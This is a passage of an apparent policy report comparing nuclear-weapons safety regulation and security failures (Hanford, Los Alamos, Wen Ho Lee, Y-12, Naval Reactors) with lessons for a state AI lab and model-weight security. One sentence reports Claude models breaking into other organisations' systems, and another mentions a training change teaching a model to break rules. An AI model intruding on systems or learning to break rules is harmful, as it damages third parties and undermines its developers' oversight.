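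The Board's recommendations can still influence the department. In 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, a manager at Hanford's waste plant, lost his position after raising doubts about whether its tanks would mix the waste safely. The Board investigated and in 2011 told the Secretary that the project's safety culture was flawed and discouraged people from raising concerns. The department accepted the recommendation and in 2012 stopped construction on the parts of the plant with the worst unresolved problems.

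The department can also refuse the Board's recommendations. In 2019 the Board recommended better protection for workers at the Savannah River site in South Carolina, where a large fire could expose them to tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The department rejected the recommendation. The Board then required a yearly report on safety improvements there, but the department missed the April 2026 deadline without explanation, according to the Board's letter that month to Energy Secretary Chris Wright.

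In 1988, the Department of Energy gained its own power to fine contractors for nuclear safety violations. But Congress exempted several non-profit operators, including the University of California, until 2005.

### The plutonium pause and the burst drum

Two failures at Los Alamos, less than a year apart, show the strengths and weaknesses of self-regulation. Both happened while a for-profit company ran the laboratory.

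If workers put too much plutonium close together, a chain reaction can start and kill anyone nearby with a burst of radiation, though the plutonium would not explode like a bomb. To prevent this, specialists in criticality safety set limits on how much plutonium can be in one place. In August 2011 technicians at the laboratory's plutonium facility broke those limits by lining up eight plutonium rods for a photograph. Nobody was hurt, but many of the specialists left around that time, and federal reviewers and the Board's staff had been reporting weaknesses in the criticality safety programme for years.

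In June 2013 the laboratory's director, Charles McMillan, paused most of the work in the building without an order from a regulator. The laboratory restarted operations in stages, and the riskiest took more than three years to resume. During this time the United States had nowhere else to make plutonium cores. McMillan's decision is good evidence that a state laboratory will sometimes stop important work for safety. But he made it nearly two years after the photograph, and a safety programme that took so long to repair must have been in poor condition well before the pause.

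The other failure involved waste that Los Alamos sent to an underground repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Some drums contained nitrate salts, which can react violently with material that burns. Workers were supposed to mix the salts with a mineral absorbent, but a revised procedure called for an "organic" one, so they used a wheat-based cat litter. On 14 February 2014 one drum heated up and burst, spreading plutonium and americium through part of the repository. A little escaped above ground, and about twenty workers received small internal doses.

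The laboratory's reviewers had approved the faulty procedure, and the department's officials had not caught the error. The department's investigators concluded that the accident was preventable. The repository did not accept waste again until 2017.

The repository already had outside regulators. New Mexico regulated the hazardous chemicals in the waste, and the EPA had certified the site for long-term disposal. Neither spotted the cat litter beforehand, so an external regulator would not necessarily have prevented the accident. After the accident, though, New Mexico obtained a settlement worth about $74 million, mostly for roads and other public works, and the department needed the state's approval to reopen the repository.

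The laboratory ordered the 2013 pause itself because it had specialists who understood the hazard and a director who eventually listened. The drum burst because the people checking the procedure missed a chemical mistake. An AI lab would face both situations. It might detect a dangerous ability it was testing for, such as weapons knowledge, but miss a small change to a training task that taught a model to break rules.

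### Why outside regulation stalled

Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary tried to end self-regulation in the 1990s. An advisory committee that the department set up concluded in December 1995 that outsiders should regulate safety at essentially all of its nuclear facilities. It suggested either the NRC or a strengthened Board. A year later O'Leary announced a plan to transfer the work to the NRC in stages over about ten years.

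Congress had already moved two of the department's uranium enrichment plants, in Kentucky and Ohio, into a government corporation that it planned to sell, and the NRC took over their safety regulation in 1997. The plants were large, old and formerly military, so this change in regulator showed that the department's facilities could operate under outside regulation.

The department and the NRC then tried the idea at three sites: a research laboratory in Berkeley, a radiochemical facility at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and a storage pool for used reactor fuel at Savannah River. The NRC found that it could regulate them without major changes. But by then the department had a new Secretary, Bill Richardson, and its officials thought the benefits were too small to justify the cost and the confusion over who was responsible for what. Richardson dropped the plan in 1999.

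The Board had also opposed outside regulation of the weapons sites, telling Congress in 1998 that it would add cost and delay without making the sites much safer. Board members knew the sites better than almost anyone outside the department, but some versions of the reform would have replaced their agency. The three trial sites were also fairly easy cases. None handled assembled weapons, so the trials didn't show whether the NRC could have regulated the most secret and dangerous work.

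Self-regulation continued unless Congress acted, and the members who funded the weapons programme had little reason to let an outsider control its schedule. No single objection to external regulation therefore had to be decisive. A state AI lab would create the same interests as soon as it began work that the military wanted, so an external regulator would be much easier to set up before then.

### The Board in 2025 and 2026

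The Board has nearly stopped functioning. It had lacked full membership since before the Covid-19 pandemic. In January 2025 its former chair retired, leaving two members, one short of a quorum, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). The acting chairman's term expired that October. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that this left only Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027.

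Much of the work continues because the Board has delegated it to staff. In October 2025, for example, the Board sent the department a report on the Los Alamos plutonium facility (Shetty 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). But after a year without a quorum, the Board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations, as The Spokesman-Review explained that month. It could then offer only informal advice, which the Secretary has no duty to answer.

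Some of the Board's troubles came from its own members rather than from the White House or Congress. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that earlier assessments had found the agency becoming less effective, largely because its members got along badly, although it had fixed most of the problems by 2025.

The department has also begun to withhold information from the DNFSB. In July 2025 the acting chairman's report to Congress listed no denied requests for the previous six months (Summers 2025). In the DNFSB's January 2026 report, Lee complained of delays but said the Secretary had not formally refused anything. The DNFSB's July 2026 report listed eight explicit denials and called the access problems the most significant in the agency's history.

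The denials mostly concern ordinary safety information. The department's weapons agency, NNSA, removed the Board's staff from a regular call in which NNSA sites discuss safety. It stopped sending them weekly reports from Y-12, a uranium plant in Tennessee. It also refused to share the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, saying the reviews were for internal use.

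At least one safety review has stopped. The Board's staff were examining the electrical testers that Pantex uses on nuclear explosives, because a stray current could be very dangerous. In March 2026 NNSA suspended its cooperation while it considered whether the Board had jurisdiction.

The dispute centres on that question. A department memo from the same month said the Secretary could refuse access to matters outside the Board's jurisdiction, and officials have since blacked out material they consider unrelated to defence nuclear facilities. The department is right that the Board's authority does not cover everything at these sites. But the law requires "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the Board considers necessary, and the Secretary may deny access only to people who lack a security clearance or have no need for the information. Congress had already intervened after a similar attempt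 in 2018 to restrict access.

*Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the dispute was still unresolved in late November 2026. The Board has a legal right to access, but with one member and no power to penalise the department, it has depended on the department's goodwill, much as METR's reviewers depended on Anthropic's when they examined the company's risk reports.

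### Rules that officials can rewrite

The department has been loosening its own safety rules at the same time. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to approve at least three experimental reactors, aiming to have all three running by 4 July 2026. Private companies would build them, some outside the national laboratories. The NRC usually regulates commercial reactors, but the department regulates these under the new programme.

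Some of the department's nuclear rules are federal regulations, and officials must publish proposed changes to them and invite comments. Others are internal directives called orders, which officials can change without telling the public. In January 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) revealed that the department had rewritten more than a dozen orders for the new reactors and shared them with the companies, but not with the public. The rewrite cut over 750 pages from the orders, about two-thirds of their length.

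The Department of Energy replaced seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, with one 23-page order. Long rules can be repetitive or obsolete, so changes in content are more informative than page counts. The department dropped the requirement to put a named engineer in charge of each critical safety system. It also raised the radiation dose to a worker that triggers an official accident investigation. The old orders prohibited most discharges of radioactive material into public sewers, while the new one calls for operators to avoid them.

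The department also removed the principle that operators should keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", not just below the legal limit. Kathryn Huff, a former head of the department's nuclear energy office, told Brumfiel that the principle was worth reconsidering because operators had sometimes applied it too strictly. But Huff thought the department had clearly loosened the rules and should have let the public discuss the changes first.

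About 30 department experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC were using the new orders to review 11 designs. Each company also had a "concierge team" of officials who reported directly to the Secretary and worked to speed up its application. This arrangement could put pressure on reviewers who wanted more time. A department lawyer told company executives that officials had to ensure the government was "no longer a barrier".

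The department published the orders in February 2026, a month after the story appeared, and insisted that it was maintaining safety standards, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). By then three companies hoped to start or finish their reactors that summer. This doesn't show that the reactors are unsafe, but it does show how quickly a body that regulates itself can change a written standard when the president sets a deadline. For these reactors, the department now has both of the jobs that Congress took from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

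The changes extend to the weapons sites. The Board has asked for drafts of revised rules on protecting workers from radiation and for a plan to increase plutonium production that may reduce safety requirements. The department had provided neither by July 2026.

### Do public owners break more rules?

A few notorious sites are not enough to show whether public ownership generally makes operators less careful. It helps to compare many public and private facilities that do the same work under the same rules, as *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) does for American power plants, hospitals and water utilities.

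They expected public operators to break more rules for two reasons. First, a public manager who needs money for new equipment has to win it from politicians or voters, while a private firm can often pass the cost to customers. Second, a regulator has less power over a public body. It can threaten to close a company, but the EPA could not realistically close the US Navy, and a public agency pays its fines with public money. A public body can also ask politicians for help. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that violated the Endangered Species Act and then got an exemption from Congress.

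The study covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. The researchers adjusted for factors such as facility size, past violations, local income, state and year.

| Outcome | Public compared with private | Statistically significant |
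|---|---|---|
| Any clean air violation in a year | 1 percentage point more likely, or about 9% in relative terms | Yes |
| Serious clean air violation in a year | 1 percentage point more likely, or about 20% | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 0.02 more a year, or 14% | Yes |
| Water testing and reporting violations | 0.18 more a year, or 29% | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean air violation | Almost no difference | No |
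| Fine after a clean air violation | 5 percentage points less likely, or about 20% | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The differences in violations are consistent but small in absolute terms. Around 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the clean air rules in a given year, so most public and private facilities complied. When the researchers included every type of large air polluter, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The evidence on punishment is weaker, because only the result for clean air fines was significant.

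The study also can't fully separate the effects of ownership from those of circumstances. A city may own its hospital or water system because no company wanted it, and the study's adjustments may not capture everything that makes such a facility harder to run. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple argument for privatisation, which can bring problems such as a loss of accountability.

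Most of the public operators in the study were local, with only 15 federal power plants and 49 federal hospitals. A national AI lab would have much less trouble finding money for safety equipment than a small town's water department, so the argument about budgets applies poorly to it. The argument about enforcement applies well, because a regulator that hesitates to fine a city hospital would probably hesitate more over a project that the president considered vital to national security. Every facility in the study also had an outside regulator with legal powers, which the department's weapons sites mostly lack.

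### Whether profit makes nuclear plants less safe

Supporters of a public lab often assume that profit leads companies to cut corners. The American electricity industry provided a partial test from the late 1990s, when price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that had to compete on price. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at those reactors with the change over the same period at reactors that the utilities kept. This method, difference-in-differences, removes industry-wide trends.

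Safety did not get worse after the sales and may have improved. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned shutdowns and fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation doses for workers. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) cautions that the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Other researchers had found that the sold reactors increased their output by about 10 percentage points, so they ran more without having more accidents.

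The improvement may not be real, though. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results do not support the fear that competition made the reactors more dangerous.

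Hausman's study provides little evidence about state ownership, because most of the sellers, like the buyers, were private companies. It compares owners with protected prices to owners exposed to the market. It also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, only the minor events that might predict one.

Hausman's explanation matters more for AI than the size of the effect. A reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stands idle. An unsafe plant is likely to stand idle because the NRC can shut it down. Hausman thinks the result might not hold under a weaker regulator. In late 2026, private AI companies in the United States don't face the threat of being shut down by a regulator. When Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic chose which activities to suspend and kept selling access to its models.

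## Spies, lost drives and intruders: the security record of the weapons laboratories

Officials defended the secrecy at Hanford and the other weapons sites as protection against spies. At Los Alamos, that secrecy failed within two years of the laboratory's opening. This failure and a long run of later ones count against Sitaraman and Pascal's judgement that government is good at guarding dangerous things. Model weights are information, which the laboratories have protected much less well than plutonium and uranium.

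### Spies at wartime Los Alamos

The Army put fences and guards around wartime Los Alamos, censored the mail and gave everyone the same post office box in Santa Fe. At least four people who worked there still spied for the Soviet Union. The most valuable was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who arrived in August 1944. He worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives, and in June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the bomb. British officials had seen a report that Fuchs had been a communist in Germany but discounted it, and the Americans accepted their word.

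The Soviet Union's first bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy of the American one. Historians often estimate that the spies saved it a year or two. Fuchs confessed in 1950, after American codebreakers had read old Soviet telegrams. The FBI also identified Theodore Hall, who had started spying at 19, but prosecutors never charged him, partly because a trial would have exposed the codebreaking. The public didn't learn about the fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, until 2019. A clean security record is even weaker evidence than a clean safety record, because a copied document is harder to notice than a burst drum and may go undetected for decades.

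### The case against Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 analysts at the Department of Energy concluded that China had obtained classified information about American warheads, including the W88, a compact warhead Los Alamos had designed for submarine missiles. The next year the department named Wen Ho Lee and his wife Sylvia as the most logical suspects. Lee was a Taiwanese-born American who worked on weapons codes at Los Alamos. The FBI opened a full investigation.

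The investigation went wrong immediately, according to the Attorney General's Review Team, a Justice Department group under the federal prosecutor Randy Bellows. Energy Department scientists had established only a limited loss of nuclear data, and the department's officials misrepresented this to the FBI. The review concluded that the government had wasted "years investigating the wrong crime" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, FAS 2001).

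Meanwhile, the investigators missed that Lee had moved weapons design codes from the laboratory's secure network to an open one and copied them onto portable tapes. The FBI could have searched his computer files at any time from 1996 to 1998, but it got bad legal advice and communicated poorly with the department. In August 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told the department not to let the investigation affect its decision about Lee's access to secrets. The department left that access unchanged until December 1998. For most of the investigation, Lee could use a vault holding 50,000 classified documents, and he made one of the most sensitive tapes in 1997.

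The New York Times reported the suspected Chinese theft on 6 March 1999, and the laboratory fired Lee two days later. Mink (2000) described the "frenzy of activity" around the reports in a speech to the House of Representatives, *Investigation and Treatment of Wen Ho Lee*. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts, none of them for spying, though 39 carried possible life sentences. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, because prosecutors insisted that his release would endanger the country.

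Testimony in August 2000 undermined the prosecution's argument. An FBI agent admitted testifying incorrectly about whether Lee had deceived a colleague, and a veteran weapons designer testified that nearly all the information on the tapes was already public. Judge James Parker also ordered the government to produce many documents. Shortly before they were due, prosecutors accepted a guilty plea to one count of mishandling secrets and dropped the other 58.

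Lee went free that day. Parker told him that he had committed a serious crime and deserved punishment, but apologised for jailing him before trial on the government's advice. *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh Concerning Wen Ho Lee Case* defended the deal as a way to find out what had happened to the codes. Lee said he had thrown the tapes away, but the FBI dug through the local landfill and didn't find them.

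Nobody proved that Lee had given China anything, or that the W88 information had come from Los Alamos. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at the laboratory, said that investigators had singled Lee out because of his ethnicity. Bellows's team rejected this. Either way, the government investigated the wrong crime and left its weapons codes exposed in the meantime.

### The Rudman panel and the creation of NNSA

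In March 1999 President Clinton asked an advisory board led by former senator Warren Rudman to examine security at the laboratories. A panel of four interviewed more than 100 witnesses in three months. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1999) described the Department of Energy as "science at its best and security of secrets at its worst", and called its security record the worst the panel's members had ever encountered.

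The guards and fences impressed the panel, but it found weaknesses in how the laboratories checked people and protected information. Some counterintelligence officers worked part-time, and some laboratory employees with security clearances took orders from foreign scientists on temporary assignment. Foreign visits to key weapons laboratories rose from 3,800 to 5,900 a year between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, but the department spent only about two-thirds of its $3.7 million counterintelligence budget in 1997. The panel thought a foreign agent would have little chance of fighting past the guards but could probably get a visitor's pass and start a conversation.

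The panel blamed a lack of clear responsibility. Sandia had answered to nine security offices. When members asked senior officials whom they reported to, the usual answer was "It depends." Managers could also outlast any reformer, since the department had had nine secretaries in 22 years. The panel concluded that the department could not reform itself. Rudman criticized federal employees more harshly than the contractors, according to Government Executive's *The Science of Secrets* (1999), so outsourcing alone can't explain the failure.

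The panel thought that government bodies could be secure. It named NASA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, as organisations that had advanced technology and kept a respectable security record. In most cases of alleged theft, it found plausible inferences but no conclusive proof. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported an objection that the panel relied on anonymous witnesses, and Rudman's reply that he had promised them anonymity.

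The panel proposed either a semi-autonomous weapons agency inside the department or a fully independent one. Congress chose the first and created NNSA, which opened in March 2000 and was supposed to give the laboratories one clear chain of command.

### Two hard drives behind a photocopier

Staff at Los Alamos found two hard drives missing on 7 May 2000, as a wildfire approached the laboratory. The drives, each about the size of a pack of cards, held information that could help someone design a bomb. They belonged to an emergency team that disables nuclear devices. Laboratory rules required staff to report a loss within eight hours, but the director didn't hear about this one until 1 June.

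Searchers found both drives behind a photocopier on 16 June, in a room they had already searched repeatedly. An official cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier* guessed that someone had left them there, too frightened to come forward. The FBI never worked out who had moved them but found no evidence of harm to national security, according to Nextgov's *FBI ends Los Alamos investigation* (2001).

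Rudman was not surprised. In Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000), he complained that the department had done little about his panel's recommendations.

The Energy Secretary, Bill Richardson, asked former senator Howard Baker and former congressman Lee Hamilton to find out what had gone wrong. Their report, *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton 2000), found that the written rules were thorough, and perhaps too numerous, but that nobody agreed on who had to enforce them. Some department officials thought it was the laboratory's job, while the laboratory's managers thought it was the department's, especially after Richardson appointed a "security czar". The contract gave the job to the University of California, but a former chair of the university's advisory committee on the laboratories told Baker and Hamilton that he had not known this.

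Fear of punishment made this worse. After the Lee affair, staff worried that an honest mistake could bring criminal charges, and a "zero tolerance" policy gave anyone who had misplaced a drive a reason not to report it. Baker and Hamilton recommended dropping the policy. An AI lab would have the same problem if engineers expected to lose their careers for reporting that they had copied model weights to the wrong machine.

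### The shutdown over disks that never existed

In July 2004 Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded a student. The director, retired admiral Pete Nanos, stopped nearly all work at the laboratory on 16 July. Most low-risk work resumed within a month, but some of the most hazardous work did not fully resume until the following year.

The disks had never existed, although someone had prepared inventory labels for them. The laboratory put the cost of the shutdown at $121 million, and NNSA put it at no more than $370 million. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), neither figure is accurate because the laboratory had not recorded how much time its staff spent on the shutdown. NNSA proposed to withhold $14.3 million from the University of California and accepted nearly all the other costs, so taxpayers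 paid for most of the shutdown.

The shutdown had some benefits. Staff identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, destroyed about 15,000 classified disks and drives, and moved the remaining 20,000 or so into 20 central stores. Nearly all the delayed programmes had caught up by late 2005. But the laboratory could have done an inventory without stopping almost all its work.

Nanos also fired four people and punished eight others, according to Physics Today's *LANL Resumes Work, Morale Stays Low* (2004). In the Los Angeles Times' *Procedures at Los Alamos Questioned*, union officials warned that his tough talk would discourage people from admitting mistakes, and said that employees had long kept quiet about missing drives because they feared retaliation. Baker and Hamilton had found much the same problem four years earlier.

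### Files in a trailer and a nun at the uranium store

In October 2006 police went to a mobile home in Los Alamos about a domestic disturbance and found drug equipment and classified files from the laboratory. A junior archivist who had worked there for a subcontractor had taken home printed pages and a portable drive that together held hundreds of classified documents. She said she had wanted to catch up on her work. Investigators found no evidence that she had passed the material to anyone, and she pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The expensive clean-up of disks and drives two years earlier had not prevented the breach. The Energy Secretary removed the head of NNSA a few months later, partly over this case.

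Physical security failed badly at the Y-12 uranium plant on 28 July 2012, when an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists reached the building that holds most of the country's highly enriched uranium. According to POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, they sang and chanted there for 20 minutes before a single guard arrived. Guards had ignored the alarms because false alarms were so common and so many cameras were broken.

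The activists didn't get inside the building, which would have been very hard to enter, but armed thieves would still have had a valuable head start. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found "troubling displays of ineptitude" and too much reliance on stopgaps in place of working equipment. Federal officials had also been leaving more of the checking to the contractors, a policy they called "eyes on, hands off". That August, when the department sent inspectors to test the guards' knowledge, someone leaked the test and its answers, as the inspector general confirmed in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012).

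### "The NNSA experiment"

Congress then set up the Augustine–Mies panel, which also criticised the laboratories' fees. In March 2014 Norman Augustine told a House subcommittee that the "NNSA experiment" of creating a semi-autonomous agency had failed, according to AIP's *Hearing Underscores Problems at the National Nuclear Security Administration* (2014). In *Interim Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, Augustine and Mies said they were worried about the long-term management of the whole enterprise but did not doubt the current viability of the nuclear deterrent.

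NNSA's new head, Frank Klotz, "categorically" rejected the panel's verdict and said it was hurting recruitment (Jacobson, 2014, *New NNSA Chief 'Categorically Rejects' Suggestion That Agency Is 'Failed Experiment'*). That November the panel still called the governance of the weapons enterprise "inefficient and ineffective" and made 19 recommendations, which the National Academies' *Summary from the Study's First Report* outlines. It wanted to move NNSA fully back into the department, under a secretary with stronger responsibility for nuclear weapons, but Congress left the agency where it was.

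So one expert panel had recommended separating the weapons work from the rest of the department, and 15 years later another recommended putting it back. The Rudman panel had warned that moving offices around would not be enough unless people also changed how they behaved. John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary who led a commission on science and security at the department, thought the reforms had made the department's muddled management dramatically worse. In *Science and Security at Risk*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he gives the example of counterintelligence. The department and NNSA had separate programmes with separate chiefs, although catching spies depends on putting scattered information together.

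### What the hackers reached

In December 2020 the Department of Energy discovered that hackers had entered its networks, including NNSA's, through a doctored update to SolarWinds software. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The department said the malicious code had reached only business networks and had not affected essential national security work.

In July 2025 attackers used a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into organisations around the world, including NNSA. Microsoft traced much of the campaign to Chinese groups. The Energy Department said the attack had affected very few of its systems, and officials knew of no loss of classified information. The trade publication CSO later reported that hackers had also used SharePoint flaws to break into systems at the Kansas City plant, which makes most of the non-nuclear parts for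 American warheads.

If these accounts are right, keeping classified networks separate worked both times. But most of the assurances come from the department itself. Personnel or purchasing records on a business network can also still help a spy. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* adds that the laboratories' AI training systems and shared cloud tools often run in less restricted places than their weapons work. Connecting these systems to companies and universities gives an intruder more ways in.

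### Scientists and guards

Scientists make progress by sharing results and arguing about them, while security officers try to limit who knows what. Hamre saw this as a conflict within national security itself, because the government wants its scientists to advance quickly and also wants to keep rivals from catching up. The conflict is especially difficult to manage when scientists are foreign-born. The Rudman panel thought the United States might never have completed the atomic bomb without immigrants, but one immigrant to Britain had given the design away.

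Hamre's commission found that security officers and scientists no longer trusted each other. The officers didn't believe scientists would protect secrets without detailed rules, and the scientists thought many of the rules were mainly for show. Baker and Hamilton heard of staff who couldn't run programs they needed because a run took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. Hamre wanted the department to heavily guard a few "islands" of very sensitive work and leave the surrounding "ocean" of ordinary research fairly open.

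The crackdowns also hurt recruitment. The Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat* (2000) reported that more people were turning down jobs at Los Alamos and that its main computer-science group was suffering "a real exodus" to better-paid private work. Some Asian American academics called for a boycott of the weapons laboratories over the treatment of Lee. After Nanos resigned in 2005, many scientists were considering early retirement, according to Rankin's *Los Alamos scientists face future*.

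The evidence for a mass departure is weaker. About 95% of employees had responded to job offers from the laboratory's new operator by May 2006, which eased fears of a brain drain, according to *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (Physics Today, 2006). The computer scientists may be the better guide for AI because, unlike bomb designers, they had other employers competing to hire them. Many leading AI researchers were born in China, so a state lab that repeated the Lee affair could lose people it would struggle to replace.

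### How the private labs compare

Private AI labs have also had security breaches. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where staff discussed their work. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers. The attacker took some customers' names and email addresses, but OpenAI said no conversations, passwords or payment details had leaked.

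Insiders have stolen from private companies too. In 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets.

These incidents look minor next to Fuchs's spying, and the Mixpanel breach, like the department's in 2020, began with a supplier. But the two records are hard to compare. The weapons laboratories have had eight decades to accumulate failures, while OpenAI has existed only since 2015. Auditors, inspectors general and congressional committees have also published the laboratories' mistakes, whereas companies can more easily keep theirs quiet. OpenAI, for example, told its staff about the 2023 intrusion but not the public or the FBI. The AI lab insiders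 who told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing weights may have been describing thefts that no company has admitted.

### Guarding something that can be copied

Lee's tapes and the drives behind the photocopier are closer precedents for model weights than the uranium at Y-12. Guards can weigh and count nuclear material such as plutonium and use detectors at the gates to pick up its radiation, and any theft leaves less of it in the vault. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

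Weights are also harder to lock away, because a developer has to load them onto many chips whenever the model runs, while a laboratory can leave most of its plutonium in a vault. But weights are large enough that a lab can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves its computers, as Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to do. They also lose much of their value as newer models appear, whereas a bomb design can stay useful for decades. The training methods in researchers' heads may stay useful longer than weights, and limits on data transfer don't protect them.

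A government can investigate people's backgrounds before giving them clearances, although British vetting missed Fuchs and Lee had a clearance throughout. It can also run its own counterintelligence and use what its spy agencies learn about foreign plans, which no company can fully match. But in the Lee case, the FBI and the department mishandled the information they had. A government can also impose heavier criminal penalties. The Atomic Energy Act allows life sentences for passing on nuclear secrets to harm the country, though ordinary law already covers some thefts from companies, as Ding's conviction shows.

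Isolated networks have the best record of these measures, at least against outsiders. They did not stop Lee or the archivist, who already had access, so a state lab would also have to control what its own staff could copy. These measures do not strictly require state ownership. Private defence contractors have held classified material under government rules for decades, and Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on one of its supercomputers. Ownership would let the government insist on the measures even when a private company would think them too slow or expensive. The government could isolate a lab that worked only for the military or on safety research, but a public option for schools and hospitals would have to keep a copy of its weights on computers that could answer outside requests.

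## Naval Reactors: a state programme with a strong safety record

Naval Reactors is the best evidence that a state body can police itself. It designs the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers, writes the rules for running them and enforces those rules. It is part of NNSA, the agency that oversees Los Alamos and Livermore, but has a far better safety record than the two labs. In more than seventy years, by its own account, it has never had a reactor accident.

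### One office from design to disposal

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, started the programme in 1948. The Navy would operate the reactors, but the Atomic Energy Commission controlled nuclear research, so Rickover set up a joint programme with authority in both. His successors still hold positions in both the Navy, as a four-star admiral, and the Department of Energy, as a deputy administrator of NNSA. Bowman (2003), in *Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, told Congress that the director serves eight years because the job needs continuity and stature. The law makes the director responsible for naval reactors from research and design to disposal, including their safety standards. It is therefore clear who is responsible for safety, whereas Los Alamos had to ask who was responsible after it lost its hard drives.

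The headquarters staff work for the government, but contractors run the programme's two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, which work only for the programme. NASA (2003) studied the programme in an exchange with the Navy and found that the contractors earned a fixed fee with no performance bonus, unlike Triad at Los Alamos. One laboratory led the design of each new reactor and the other reviewed it. Different companies ran the laboratories then, but Fluor Marine Propulsion now runs both (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025), which may make the reviews less independent.

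Naval Reactors has also stayed at the technical frontier. In 1948 nobody knew how to build a reactor for a ship, but the first nuclear submarine, Nautilus, put to sea less than seven years later. Its first load of fuel lasted about 62,000 miles, while current submarines and carriers can travel more than a million miles on one load.

### How headquarters keeps control

In 2003 the headquarters had about 380 people, including 300 engineers, and another 240 worked in field offices at laboratories, shipyards and other sites. About 50 people reported directly to Bowman, then the director. The field representatives work for headquarters rather than for the site they watch, and they can stop unsafe work. The heads of their offices write to the director every two weeks, and ships' captains write at least quarterly.

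The director interviews every officer who applies to run a reactor and makes the final decision. New officers spend 24 weeks in classrooms and another 24 training on a working reactor, then qualify again on their own ship. Most operators must requalify every two years. An examining board visits each ship annually to test the crew and watch its emergency drills. Before a new ship's reactor starts up for the first time, a headquarters team examines the crew and the director personally gives permission.

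Naval Reactors makes technical decisions by letter. The engineer who drafts a letter sends it to every colleague whose work it affects, and a copy goes to the director. If the engineers can't agree, the objectors write down their case and the director hears both sides. At Livermore, Woodruff's objections to Teller's claims went unsent because his director preferred that. Naval Reactors would have required him to put them in writing, though its director would still have made the final decision.

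Staff also report very small problems. Congress's auditors reviewed more than 1,700 of about 12,000 reports from the programme's land-based reactors and found mostly trivial matters, such as blown fuses and loose wires. This is a good sign, because staff who report minor faults will probably report serious ones too.

The system doesn't prevent all dishonesty. In 2007 an inspection revealed that sailors on the submarine Hampton had skipped checks on the reactor's water and faked the records. In 2014 the Navy expelled 34 sailors from the programme for cheating on exams at a training site in Charleston.

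### What "no reactor accident" covers

By December 2024 Naval Reactors was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is a reactor-year). *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, in The Canadian Record, gives a newer Navy count of more than 7,700. If accidents happened at random about once every 2,500 reactor-years, there would be only about a 5% chance of going this long without one, so the true rate is probably lower.

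The official claim is that there has been no reactor accident and no release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. The Navy's training material, which NASA reproduced, shows a pyramid of problems with a reactor accident at the top and incidents, near misses and minor deficiencies below it. NASA's equivalent of a reactor accident was the loss of a space shuttle, so "no reactor accident" means there has been no catastrophe, though there may have been many smaller failures.

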